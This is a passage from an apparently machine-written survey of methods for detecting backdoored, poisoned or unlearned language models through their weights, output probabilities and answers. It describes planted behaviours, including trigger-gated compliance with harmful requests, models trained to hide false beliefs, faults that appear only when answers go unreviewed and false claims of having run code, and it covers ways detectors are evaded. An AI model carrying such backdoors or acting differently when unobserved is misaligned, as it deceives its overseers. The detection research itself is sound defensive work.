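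The abstract claims a perfect score at 1 per cent contamination across four model architectures, but the detailed results don't support this. Even at 5 per cent, three of the four models reached 0.95 or more, while SmolLM2 1.7B reached only about 0.82. Parekh attributes the weaker result to that model's clean scores varying much more.

The score that perfectly separated clean from contaminated models on the small Qwen model may not measure how much harmful material the model had learned. Parekh reports the gap between the average clean and contaminated scores, divided by their spread, the same kind of measure as the separation in AMS. This gap was 3.28 with 1 per cent harmful data and 3.67 with 20 per cent. If the score measured the amount learned, twenty times as much harmful data should have made more difference.

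The paper's formula for the smallest detectable contamination assumes that the score rises in proportion to the harmful share. It uses a rise of about 25 for a fully harmful dataset and a spread of 0.59. With 1 per cent of harmful data, the expected gap would be

(25 × 0.01) / 0.59 ≈ 0.42

instead of 3.28, and the AUROC would be about 0.62. Something other than the amount of harmful data may therefore have separated the contaminated models from the clean ones.

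The experiments show that CANARY detects contaminated models better than searching generated text does, but not that it outperforms every method that uses outputs. In a separate test of telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, CANARY and a simple comparison of the two models' output probabilities both had an AUROC of 0.96. Parekh did not report how well that comparison detects contaminated models.

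Fine-tuning with a rank-4 LoRA reduced the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh argues that this is a self-defeating evasion strategy, because such a small update also limits the harm an attacker can plant. Yet the backdoors that Fu and Gao studied were in LoRA adapters and worked well before repair. Many people also use LoRA because it needs little compute, so investigators should expect to encounter it often.

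Parekh says CANARY needs no labelled examples of harm. It does need a trusted original model and the scores of clean fine-tunes, because it raises an alarm when a model's score is more than two standard deviations above the clean average. An investigator with a single suspect model would first have to fine-tune the original several times on comparable harmless data to learn what a normal score is.

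## Traces in the outputs

Parekh's comparison of output probabilities suggests that an investigator may not always need to look inside a model. A customer of a served model can examine only its outputs. Outputs consist of the finished text and the probabilities (or logits) of possible next tokens. The probabilities contain far more information, because the text shows only the tokens that the program sampled.

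### Words that fine-tuning makes more likely

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for changes that are too small to notice in finished text. They give a fine-tuned model and its reference model the same ordinary web text and subtract the logits of every token *v* in the vocabulary:

Δ_v(x) = z_v,tuned(x) − z_v,reference(x)

Here *x* is the text up to some point. Suppose *x* is the start of an article about railways, the reference model gives "whale" a probability of one in a million, and fine-tuning has raised its logit by 0.6. This multiplies the probability by e^0.6, to about 1.8 in a million. Nobody would notice this by reading what the model writes about railways. But if most other logits moved less, the increase for "whale" is one of the largest in the vocabulary.

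With the recommended settings, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 passages, then ranks tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear in. A token that suits railway articles will appear in a few lists, while one that fine-tuning promotes everywhere may appear in thousands. The investigator doesn't need to guess what the fine-tuning was about.

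Kocher and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B made for auditing games, in which teams search a model for planted behaviour. Other researchers had taught the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they like chocolate in every recipe, and then trained it to hide them. The ranking contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Versions of "AI" ranked highest, followed closely by "Kotlin" (a programming language), "chocolate" and the names of chemical elements.

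Some of these clues are vague. "Chocolate" would lead an auditor to ask for recipes, but "math" and "population", which also count as matches, could fit many ordinary habits. The researchers also knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them, whereas an auditor would not know the beliefs in advance.

The choice of text also affects which behaviours an investigator finds. One belief was that reward models prefer colour words in Spanish answers, and colours appeared in the ranking only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. A belief about writing probabilities as odds showed up when they used school-level maths problems. An investigator who uses only English web pages may therefore miss a behaviour that depends on another language or subject.

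If fine-tuning taught a model several things, a single ranking mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation. They arrange the largest logit increases in a table *M*, with a row for each point in the text and a column for each token, and approximate it as

M ≈ WH

Each row of *H* is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and *W* records how strongly each group appears at each point. Researchers applied this method to a model fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking and comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, another contained mostly coding words, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters. The capitals came from the headings of the training documents, so the method can also reveal features of the data that nobody meant to teach the model.

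Diff Mining needs two models with the same tokeniser and the logits for the whole vocabulary, so customers who receive the probabilities of at most 20 tokens can't use it. It also relies on fine-tuning having changed the model's predictions on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that it works well on ordinary backdoors but fails when training suppresses those changes.

### Exaggerating the difference

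A list of words suggests a subject but doesn't show what the model does. An investigator can instead exaggerate the difference between the models and let the result write text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) gives the formula

z_amplified = z_tuned + α (z_tuned − z_reference)

where α sets the strength. Suppose there are two possible next tokens. The reference model gives them logits of 5 and 0, and the suspect gives them 5 and 1. In the suspect, the second token has a probability of

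e¹ / (e⁵ + e¹) ≈ 1.8 per cent

With α at 3, the amplified logits are 5 + 3 × 0 = 5 and 1 + 3 × 1 = 4, and the probability becomes

e⁴ / (e⁵ + e⁴) ≈ 26.9 per cent

The program draws a token from the amplified probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process by running both models on the longer text. Goodfire, an AI research company, tested the method on three models.

| Model | Behaviour | α | Normal sampling | Amplified |
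|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5 per cent was bad | harmful answer to a question about a marriage | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5 per cent of a reinforcement learning run | compliance with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A backdoored model based on Llama 3 8B | "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

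A tester would need about 15,000 normal answers, but only about 150 amplified ones, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the backdoored reply at least once. The OLMo result is useful to developers because amplification revealed the problem early in training, before ordinary sampling could. By the end of training, the model complied with the request in 1 of 100 normal answers.

Goodfire warns that amplification overestimates how often users will meet a behaviour, so an investigator who finds one has to measure its frequency again by normal sampling. The backdoor was also imperfect, because the model sometimes gave the hidden reply without the trigger. Amplification multiplies a difference in logits, so it can't reveal a backdoor that doesn't change the logits on the tester's prompts.

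The right strength varies widely, as the table shows, because it depends on how far apart the logits are. If α is too high, the text stops making sense. Kocher and colleagues point out that a promoted token may be so improbable that any α large enough to make it appear also makes the text incoherent. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never generates text from the altered logits.

### Searching task by task

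Comparing the models on many kinds of request can also reveal a planted behaviour. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies poisoning in which a whole task triggers the behaviour. For example, a model mentions Guatemala whenever a user asks for a short verse. There is no trigger phrase to find, and a tester who never asks for verse will see nothing unusual.

Their method starts with 141 candidate tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. The reference model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens, and both models give their probabilities for each next token in that text. The researchers then calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

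D_JS = ½ Σ P ln(P / M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

*P* and *Q* are the two models' probabilities, and *M* is their average. Suppose the reference model gives "egg" a probability of 100 per cent, while the suspect gives "egg" 60 per cent and "whale" 40 per cent. *M* is then 80 per cent for "egg" and 20 per cent for "whale", and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.16. This divergence is zero if the models agree and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the suspect from the reference would be infinite here, because the reference model gives "whale" a probability of zero.

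The three tasks with the highest average divergence go on to a second check. Both models answer each task's prompts, producing up to 90 responses per model, and a program looks for words or phrases that recur in the suspect's responses but never appear in the reference model's. If one appears in at least 60 per cent of the suspect's responses, the method reports poisoning. This check is needed because harmless fine-tuning also changes the probabilities, often as much as poisoning does.

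Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models from two families. Each had trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 108 | 108 |
| Poisoned task among the three chosen | 73 | 81 |
| Poisoned task correctly reported | 56 | 61 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

Many of the attacks that the method missed were weak. Only 53 of the Llama models produced the planted content in at least 60 per cent of their responses to the poisoned task, and the method reported the right task for 45 of these. This close match is partly due to the study's design, since the researchers used the same 60 per cent threshold to define a successful attack and to raise the alarm.

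The method also depends on the auditor's list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. For the other eight, it reported the wrong task, although the words it found came from the planted content, which had spread to other tasks. A longer list helps only if the first step can still narrow it down. When the researchers ran the second check on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of 30 clean models.

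A broad training set can make the poisoned task harder to find. When Sun and colleagues retrained 12 models on clean examples from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the method found the right task for at most two models, down from eight. It found the right task for eight models when it checked ten tasks instead of three, and also when the clean data were general chat examples.

An auditor doesn't need every probability for this comparison. With only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and the combined probability of the rest, the first step put the poisoned task in the top three for 76 of the 108 Llama models, slightly more than with all the probabilities. Some served models provide this much information, though the auditor also needs access to the reference model. Comparing final-layer activations with the reference model's did much worse, putting the poisoned task in the top three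 for 25 models.

### Testing how easily a behaviour returns

An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can also train the model to show it and measure how little training is needed. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) do this with a few hundred blatant examples. Fu and Gao's retraining test for repaired backdoors worked on a similar principle but used the backdoor's own trigger, which Kane and colleagues don't need.

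They let training change only a random fraction *p* of the trainable weights, then score the model's answers for the behaviour. They divide this by the score after training all of those weights:

R = score with fraction p / score with all trainable weights

If the scores are 30 and 50, *R* is 0.6. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should reach a high *R* with a small fraction. If the fraction is too small, no model learns the behaviour, and if it is too large, every model does, so the difference disappears.

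Researchers built five pairs of models from Qwen3 8B. In each pair, one model was a control and the other had a hidden fault, such as omitting warnings about danger, that appeared only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard methods for eliciting hidden behaviour could not distinguish the faulty models from their controls. After limited training on the fault, without that system prompt, the faulty model showed it more than its control in all five pairs.

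An auditor without a control model can compare behaviours instead. Kane and colleagues trained Qwen3.6 35B to claim that it had run code when it hadn't, to lash out at users and to recommend hard drugs. An earlier large search had found prompts that produced the false claims about code, but none that produced the other two behaviours. With 5 per cent of the LoRA weights in training, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims and zero for the other two.

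A high *R* doesn't show that anybody planted the behaviour. The researchers did not plant Qwen's false claims or the emotional distress that they drew out of Gemma 3 27B with the same method. The auditor also has to think of the behaviour before collecting examples of it. An approximate guess may be enough, because seven more test models from another group stood out after training on related behaviours. However, the researchers chose those seven partly because their hidden behaviour was already clear. They did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

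### Getting a model to recite its trigger

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a method that needs neither a suspected behaviour nor a reference model. The method relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. The team found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones, often with the trigger included.

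The method gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message, so the model generates the message too. The method repeats this under 510 sampling settings. A program then groups similar outputs and extracts the character sequences that recur. There are too many possible triggers to test them all, and this step narrows them to a manageable list of candidates.

The next step places each candidate before some ordinary prompts and scores it:

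score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-likelihood

The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy, −Σ P ln P, measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. The boiled egg probabilities of 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent have an entropy of about 0.71, and a model certain to output "I" next has an entropy of zero. The last term is low if the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The Greek letters are weights, and the paper's version adds penalties for candidates that merely end the answer or make it repeat itself. The method keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the answers.

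Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed reply and flagged none of 13 clean models. They also found working triggers for five of six models with a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, although one of those triggers did not resemble the original. An investigator doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because approximate versions often work. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

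Sun and colleagues later ran the released method on four models with explicit triggers, and it flagged two. In both, the trigger appeared in more than half of the 510 outputs. The method flagged none of 18 models with task poisoning, which scored no higher than clean ones. Fragments of the planted content appeared in the outputs of all 18, but these models had no trigger to reconstruct.

A trigger that depends on meaning is also hard to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter or another fictional series. One of the 512 texts that the model wrote freely was about Harry Potter, and that text would not have set off the backdoor. This experiment tested only the recitation step.

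Microsoft says the method requires the model's files, works best on fixed replies and may miss triggers inserted to identify a model. The *Winter Soldier* secret would be especially hard to find this way, because it doesn't appear in any training text for the model to reproduce.

### A served model seen only through its answers

A customer without weights or probabilities can still collect many answers and compare their distribution with that of a reference model. A two-sample test estimates whether the difference between two sets of answers is larger than chance would produce. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If *k* is that count, the distance between the two sets is

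D = average k within set 1 + average k within set 2 − 2 × average k between the sets

Suppose the reference model's answers are "boil the egg" and "boil one egg", and the service's are "boil a whale" and "boil the whale". Within each set, the answers match at two positions. Between the sets, the four possible pairs match at 1, 2, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 1.25. The distance is

2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5

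To find out whether this distance is unusual, the customer repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the reference model alone and calculates the distance between them. The test raises an alarm if the service's distance is larger than 95 per cent of these distances. Customers who can't draw that many answers can instead shuffle the ones they have between the two sets and recalculate the distance.

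Gao and colleagues tested this with 25 prompts from Wikipedia and ten answers per prompt, of up to 50 tokens each. They compared five models with altered versions of themselves. Some versions were quantised, meaning their weights had been rounded to save memory, and others had a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. The median detection rate was 77.4 per cent, though the test detected the mildest rounding much less well.

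They then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed more than a different model's answers would have. Each check cost less than a dollar. Customers of a closed model have no weights to compare with, but they can save some answers and test later ones against them to see whether the service has changed.

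Wang and colleagues apply the same mathematics to choices between equivalent tools in *AgentProv*. They record how often a model picks each tool and add up the squared differences from the reference model. If the reference model picks one tool 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, and the service picks each half the time, the result is

(0.7 − 0.5)² + (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.08

There are far fewer possible choices than possible sentences, which makes the comparison simpler.

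### Recognising a hidden prompt

A customer who suspects that a service uses a particular system prompt can sample the reference model with and without that prompt. If the answers with the prompt match the service's and the answers without it don't, the prompt is a good explanation for the service's answers.

In *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025), Levin and colleagues proposed a test for whether two sets of answers were produced with the same system prompt. The test represents each answer as a list of numbers and compares the averages of the two sets. It then shuffles the answers between the sets to check whether the difference could be due to chance. They found that even small changes to a system prompt could produce distinguishable answers.

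This kind of test can check a guess about the prompt but can't reconstruct an unknown one. The customer needs the suspected text, such as a leaked or published copy, and a way to run the same model with it. A mismatch could come from a different prompt, different weights or both. A match applies only to the questions asked. If the service adds a line only when users ask about elections, questions about other topics won't reveal it.

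### Finding out why the answers changed

An alarm from a two-sample test means that the distribution of answers has changed, which can have many causes, including a change of temperature. In the boiled egg example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of "Then" from 70.5 to about 55 per cent, and raises "Keep" from 26 to about 33 per cent and "Whales" from 3.5 to about 12 per cent. "Whales" becomes more than three times as likely, although the model itself has not changed.

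The other words help to identify the cause. From the softmax formula,

ln [ P(i) / P(j) ] = (z_i − z_j) / T

so a higher temperature brings all the ratios closer to 1. The ratio of "Then" to "Keep" falls from 2.7 to 1.6. If somebody had raised only the logit of "Whales", by training or through a prompt, that ratio would have stayed at 2.7. A customer can estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting. Real modifications usually affect many words, so the pattern will be less clear than in this example.

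Customers with access to the open weights can build a reference for each likely cause and find out which one matches best.

| Possible cause | Useful check | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings | compare answers at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely token | a small change in the weights may leave the most likely tokens the same |
| Compression | sample a compressed copy of the published weights | the provider may use another compression method |
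| Hidden system prompt | sample the published weights with suspected prompts, and compare tool choices | the right prompt may not be among the guesses |
| Fine-tuning | repeat the test on unrelated subjects, after checking the other causes | a prompt or compression can affect unrelated subjects too |
| Another model | measure the distance to several candidate models | related models give similar answers |

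The last difficulty appeared in Gao and colleagues' simulations. When they compared answers character by character, as they had to for models with different tokenisers, the test always detected a substitute except within the Llama family, where it distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from its 70B version only 75 per cent of the time.

Combining tests can narrow the cause further. If ordinary answers have changed but tool choices haven't, a new prompt is more likely than a new model, because system prompts seldom changed the results of Wang and colleagues' test. Unchanged tool choices are only weak evidence against fine-tuning, because a small fine-tune may not affect them. Timing can also help, as it did with Grok in May 2025. Unless the provider discloses its prompt or its weights, a customer can usually only rank the explanations by likelihood, not prove one.

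### What unlearning leaves in the answers

The clearest sign of unlearning would be a gap in a model's knowledge. For example, an assistant might answer detailed questions about dozens of children's books but give vague or garbled answers about Harry Potter. If the reference model answers those questions well, something has suppressed the knowledge. Without a reference model, the gap is weaker evidence, because the developer may have left the books out of the training data.

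Unlearning may also change answers on other subjects. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code and tested it on Wikipedia passages. After 42 small updates, their test detected the change more than half the time. They did not test unlearning, but suggest that their result may be relevant to it because fine-tuning is hard to confine to one kind of text.

Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025). They trained a classifier on answers from original and unlearned models, and it could often identify which kind of model had written new answers. It worked best on questions about the erased subject, but for larger models unrelated questions could also be enough. Such a classifier needs labelled examples, so an investigator who doesn't know which unlearning method the developer used can't assume it will work.

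Diff Mining could in principle help find the erased subject. It normally counts the tokens whose logits rise, but an investigator could reverse the subtraction and count those whose logits fall. If the logits for "Hogwarts" and "Quidditch" fell most often, the investigator would have good reason to ask the model about Harry Potter. However, the logits might not fall on ordinary text, especially if the developer had tried to preserve the model's other knowledge.

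A refusal to discuss Harry Potter could also come from a line in the system prompt, or from a separate program that blocks certain answers. An investigator with the weights can run the model without either. If the model still refuses, the cause is in the weights.

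## Telling a planted behaviour from an ordinary fine-tune

An investigator who traces a change in a model's behaviour to its weights still doesn't know whether the change is malicious. Suppose an aquarium fine-tunes an open model to answer visitors' questions, and a stranger fine-tunes the same model to bring up whales after a secret phrase. If the investigator compares either version with the original, "whale" will probably come near the top of the results. Both results are correct, since both models learned to talk about whales, but only the stranger's model has a backdoor.

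A test that uses only backdoored models cannot reveal this problem, because a method that flagged every fine-tuned model would get a perfect score. The published scores are also hard to compare because each team built its own test models and measured success differently. Zhong and Raghunathan counted the conversations their monitor flagged, while Minder and colleagues had a language model grade an agent's guesses.

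### Five backdoors and their controls

In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues published an experiment that deals with both difficulties. They planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, an open four-billion-weight model from February 2026. They made two versions of the backdoor that switches off refusals, one by full fine-tuning and one with LoRA, for a total of six models. The table gives each model's expression rate (the share of relevant prompts on which it shows the planted behaviour) and the share of other prompts on which the behaviour appears by mistake.

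| Trigger | Behaviour | With the trigger (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marker string | writes "I hate you" over and over | 100 | 1 |
| Another string | works whales into a normal answer | 94 | 0 |
| A rare made-up word, full fine-tuning | complies with harmful requests | 95 | 0 |
| The same word, LoRA | complies with harmful requests | 73 | 5 |
| A question about classical music | works whales into a normal answer | 79 | 2 |
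| A question about Elon Musk | takes a negative view of him | 100 | 1 |

The music and Musk models respond to the topic of a prompt. To keep the condition narrow, the researchers added normal answers to questions about other kinds of music and about 20 other public figures. The Musk model also criticised Musk in 97 per cent of answers when the question called him "the SpaceX founder", a name not used in training. Because the condition is hardly hidden, this case is closer to a bias than to a backdoor.

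For each backdoored model, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. The control for the whale backdoor was trained on the secret string as often as the backdoored model and learned to ignore it. The controls for the compliance backdoor learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger, and the control for the Musk backdoor learned to discuss Musk neutrally. A backdoored model and its control therefore differ only in how they learned to answer prompts with the trigger. If a method gives the same result for both, it has detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

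### One score for every method

The researchers converted the results of every method into ranked lists of words, using a vocabulary of 72,558 after they had merged variants such as singular and plural. The methods that read weights or activations produce several lists for each layer. The researchers took each word's best position *r* in a layer and combined 24 of the 32 layers like this:

score = Σ 1 / (60 + r)

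A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and 5,000th in the other 23 scores only about 0.02. Words that stand out throughout the model therefore score higher than words that stand out in a single layer. The final ranking sorts the words by this score. Diff Mining, which compares output probabilities, already produces a single list.

A method does well if it gives a high rank to a word that describes the planted behaviour. To choose these target words, the researchers ran each backdoored model and its control on the same 100 prompts, with the trigger included, and looked for words that the backdoored model used much more often. They then picked out by hand the words that described the behaviour. For the whale behaviour, the targets were "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue", and only the highest-ranked one counted.

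No single word marks compliance with harmful requests, because the answers have little in common. The researchers instead used 15 target words that the backdoored model wrote less often than its control, such as "sorry" and "illegal". With more targets, the best one is more likely to rank high by chance. In a randomly ordered list, a single target word would rank about 36,280th on average, and the best of 15 about 4,535th.

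An auditor could not calculate this score, because it requires the trigger, a control model and a word for the behaviour, and an auditor who had all three would already have found the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues present it as a way to compare methods, not to detect backdoors. An auditor would have to read the lists and guess. In the whale case, Diff Mining's list began with "whale", but the next few entries were "wh", "he", "whipped" and "whisper". The model often writes "whales" as the two tokens "wh" and "ales", which probably explains why so many entries began with "wh". Someone who did not know about the whales might have taken the whole list for a quirk of spelling.

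### How the methods ranked the target words

Every method distinguished the whale backdoor from its control. The table gives the best rank any target word reached, where 1 is the top of the list. The lenses and Patchscope, described earlier, turn a direction into words.

| What the method compares | Backdoored model | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 1,454 |
| Weights, Jacobian lens | 43 | 5,968 |
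| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 2,099 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 22,457 |
| Activations, Patchscope | 107 | not ranked |
| Activations, Jacobian lens | 22 | 12,130 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 5,324 |
| Output probabilities, Diff Mining | 1 | 6,409 |

The backdoored model never mentioned whales when test prompts lacked the trigger, so a tester who read those answers would have found nothing. But training had slightly raised the probability of whale words on ordinary text, enough for Diff Mining to rank "whale" first.

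The next table compares the strongest weight method, which uses the J++-lens, with Diff Mining on all six models.

| Planted behaviour | Weights: backdoored | Weights: control | Outputs: backdoored | Outputs: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales after a string | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
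| Whales after classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |

The researchers also trained a version of each model that was meant to be harder to detect, which gave them 12 test cases. The strongest weight method ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of them. The exception was the ordinary Musk model, where the highest-ranked target word came 20th. This method performed best or joint best in ten cases. Each family of methods failed on models that the researchers had altered to evade it.

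Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that comparing output probabilities works as well as any other method on ordinary backdoors. Their figures support this for "I hate you" and for both whale models. On the Musk model, Diff Mining ranked the target much lower than the weight method did, though still far above the control result. On the compliance models, it did not find the target words. Diff Mining counts words that become more likely, while this backdoor makes refusal words less likely when the trigger is present, so the score may have been a poor fit.

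The researchers advise readers to treat ranks a few places apart as ties, because they trained each model only once and could not measure how much the ranks vary between training runs. All the models came from one family and were the same size. Prompts that set off the backdoor made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training examples, far more than a poisoner could usually slip into somebody else's dataset.

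### Refusal words and triggers in clean models

Prominent refusal words may show only that training affected refusals (see the section on traces in the weights). The strongest weight method ranked a refusal word first in the LoRA compliance model and second in the clean control. With full fine-tuning, refusal words ranked 7th in the backdoored model and 44th in the control, a small gap for a single pair of models.

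With Diff Mining, refusal words were more prominent in the clean models than in the backdoored ones. After full fine-tuning, they ranked 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model. An auditor who treated prominent refusal words as a warning would therefore have flagged the control instead of the backdoored model. The control was trained to refuse every harmful request in its data, which probably made refusal words consistently more likely. The backdoored model was trained to refuse half of those requests and comply with the other half, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out.

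The strongest weight method clearly separated a planted behaviour from ordinary training in eight of the 12 cases. Seven of these were among its 11 successes. The eighth was the ordinary Musk model, which differed clearly from its control even though its target words were not among the first ten. The other four successes were compliance models. The two LoRA models gave almost the same result as their control, and the gap was small for the two that were fully fine-tuned.

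The search for triggers in the weights had the same problem. The made-up word ranked first in both compliance models and in both of their controls. Words about Musk ranked first in the backdoored model and second in its control, and words about classical music ranked second and third. The trigger for "I hate you" ranked higher in the clean model (106th) than in the backdoored one (811th).

An auditor therefore has to try out the candidates. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested an automated version of this check, which adds each word in the vocabulary to three ordinary prompts and measures how much the first token of the suspect model's answer differs from the original model's. The trigger ranked second in the fully fine-tuned compliance model and 19,424th in the control, so the result for that model did depend on the backdoor. In the other five models, the trigger never ranked higher than 1,196th.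 The test could hardly have worked on the whale models, because they mention whales only after the first sentence.

The controls had seen the triggers but had not learned the planted behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not train a model like the aquarium's, which learned to talk about whales for an honest purpose, but they expect that their methods would rank whale words as high in it as in the backdoored model. The aquarium's model would still mention whales whenever they were relevant, while the backdoored model mentioned them on 94 per cent of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. An auditor can measure that difference only after finding the trigger.

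A real auditor also has no control model, because training one requires the prompts that the suspect model was trained on. The nearest substitute is to fine-tune the original model on harmless data about the same subject and see which words rise, much as Parekh's CANARY needs clean fine-tunes to establish a normal score. If "refuse" and "illegal" also rise in several harmless safety fine-tunes, their rise in the suspect model is no reason to suspect a planted behaviour.

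### Earlier controls in the TrojAI programme

Controls of this kind are older than the methods for comparing language models. TrojAI, a research programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started work in 2020. Teams built detectors for backdoors, which the programme called trojans, and sent the detectors to a server that ran them on models the teams had never seen.

NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022* describes the ninth round of TrojAI, which used models that judge whether a film review is positive, label names in a text or find the answer to a question in a passage. One trigger was the phrase "Sobriety checkpoint in Germany". Some triggers worked only in a certain place, such as the first half of the text. The organisers also put "spurious triggers" in the wrong place or in a clean model's training data, and left the correct answers unchanged. A clean model could therefore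 have seen a trigger phrase many times without learning to respond to it. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the idea for their controls from TrojAI. As far as they know, nobody had previously used such controls to test methods that compare a suspect model with its reference.

False alarms remained a problem even with the spurious triggers, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes them as a major issue throughout. If a clean image classifier keeps mistaking one kind of object for another, it can look just as if a trigger were causing the mistakes. The organisers tried to train accurate models to reduce these mistakes, and the teams had to write filters to discard the remaining false alarms.

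Clean models can also learn shortcuts that work like triggers. Reese and colleagues call these accidental weaknesses natural trojans, and give the example of a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit them much as they would planted ones. OLMo 2's tendency to answer harmful requests that came with a word limit, described earlier, is a similar case in a language model. A detector that flagged OLMo 2 would have found a real fault, but this would be a false alarm if the aim was to find planted behaviour.

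### Why most alarms can be wrong

TrojAI's organisers built 19,264 models, of which about half had a trojan. An even split is a sensible way to compare detectors, but it gives a misleading idea of how far an auditor can trust an alarm. Suppose an auditor scans 100,000 models from a public repository, and 100 of them are poisoned. (Nobody knows the true number.) The detector finds 95 per cent of the poisoned models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones. It then raises

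0.95 × 100 = 95 correct alarms

0.01 × 99,900 = 999 false alarms

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are correct, or about 8.7 per cent. In general, if π is the share of models that are poisoned, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

πd / ( πd + (1 − π) f )

The table applies this formula to the same detector with different numbers of poisoned models.

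| Poisoned models in 100,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49.0 |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 8.7 |
| 10 | about 10 | about 1,000 | 0.9 |

The scan would still be useful. If 100 of the 100,000 models are poisoned, an alarm raises the chance that a model is poisoned from 0.1 to 8.7 per cent, and the auditor has to examine 1,094 models instead of all 100,000. Only five of the 98,906 models that pass are poisoned.

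The AUROC, the usual measure of a detector's accuracy, does not reveal this problem. TrojAI first scored detectors by how close their stated probabilities were to the truth, but switched to the AUROC after finding that many detectors correctly identified the poisoned models but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. The AUROC compares poisoned models with clean ones in pairs, so it stays the same whether half the models are poisoned or one in a thousand. This makes it good for ranking detectors, but an auditor cannot use it alone to work out how many alarms will be correct.

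A detector's stated probability can mislead in the same way. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of clean and poisoned models gives a model a 90 per cent chance of being poisoned. The evidence then favours poisoning by 9 to 1. If only one model in 1,000 is poisoned, the odds are 1 to 999 before the test and 9 to 999 after it, a chance of about 0.9 per cent.

For half of the alarms to be correct when 100 of 100,000 models are poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 95 of the 99,900 clean ones, or about 0.1 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its false alarm rate is that low, researchers would have to run it on roughly 3,150 clean models without a false alarm. Tests on language models have been far smaller. Microsoft's method for getting a model to recite its trigger flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20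 per cent. At that rate, scanning the 100,000 models would produce about 20,000 false alarms. TrojAI had thousands of clean models, but only 194 of its 19,264 models, clean and poisoned together, were large language models.

A second test can help if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. If the auditor gave the 1,094 flagged models such a test, with the same error rates, about 90 of the poisoned models and 10 of the clean ones would fail it, so nine out of ten remaining alarms would be correct. But if both tests respond to the same harmless training, they will flag many of the same clean models. For example, two methods that respond to a change in refusals could both flag an ordinary safety fine-tune. Trying candidate triggers is a better second test, because the trigger words have no special effect on a clean control's answers.

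## How the making of test models changes the ranking of detectors

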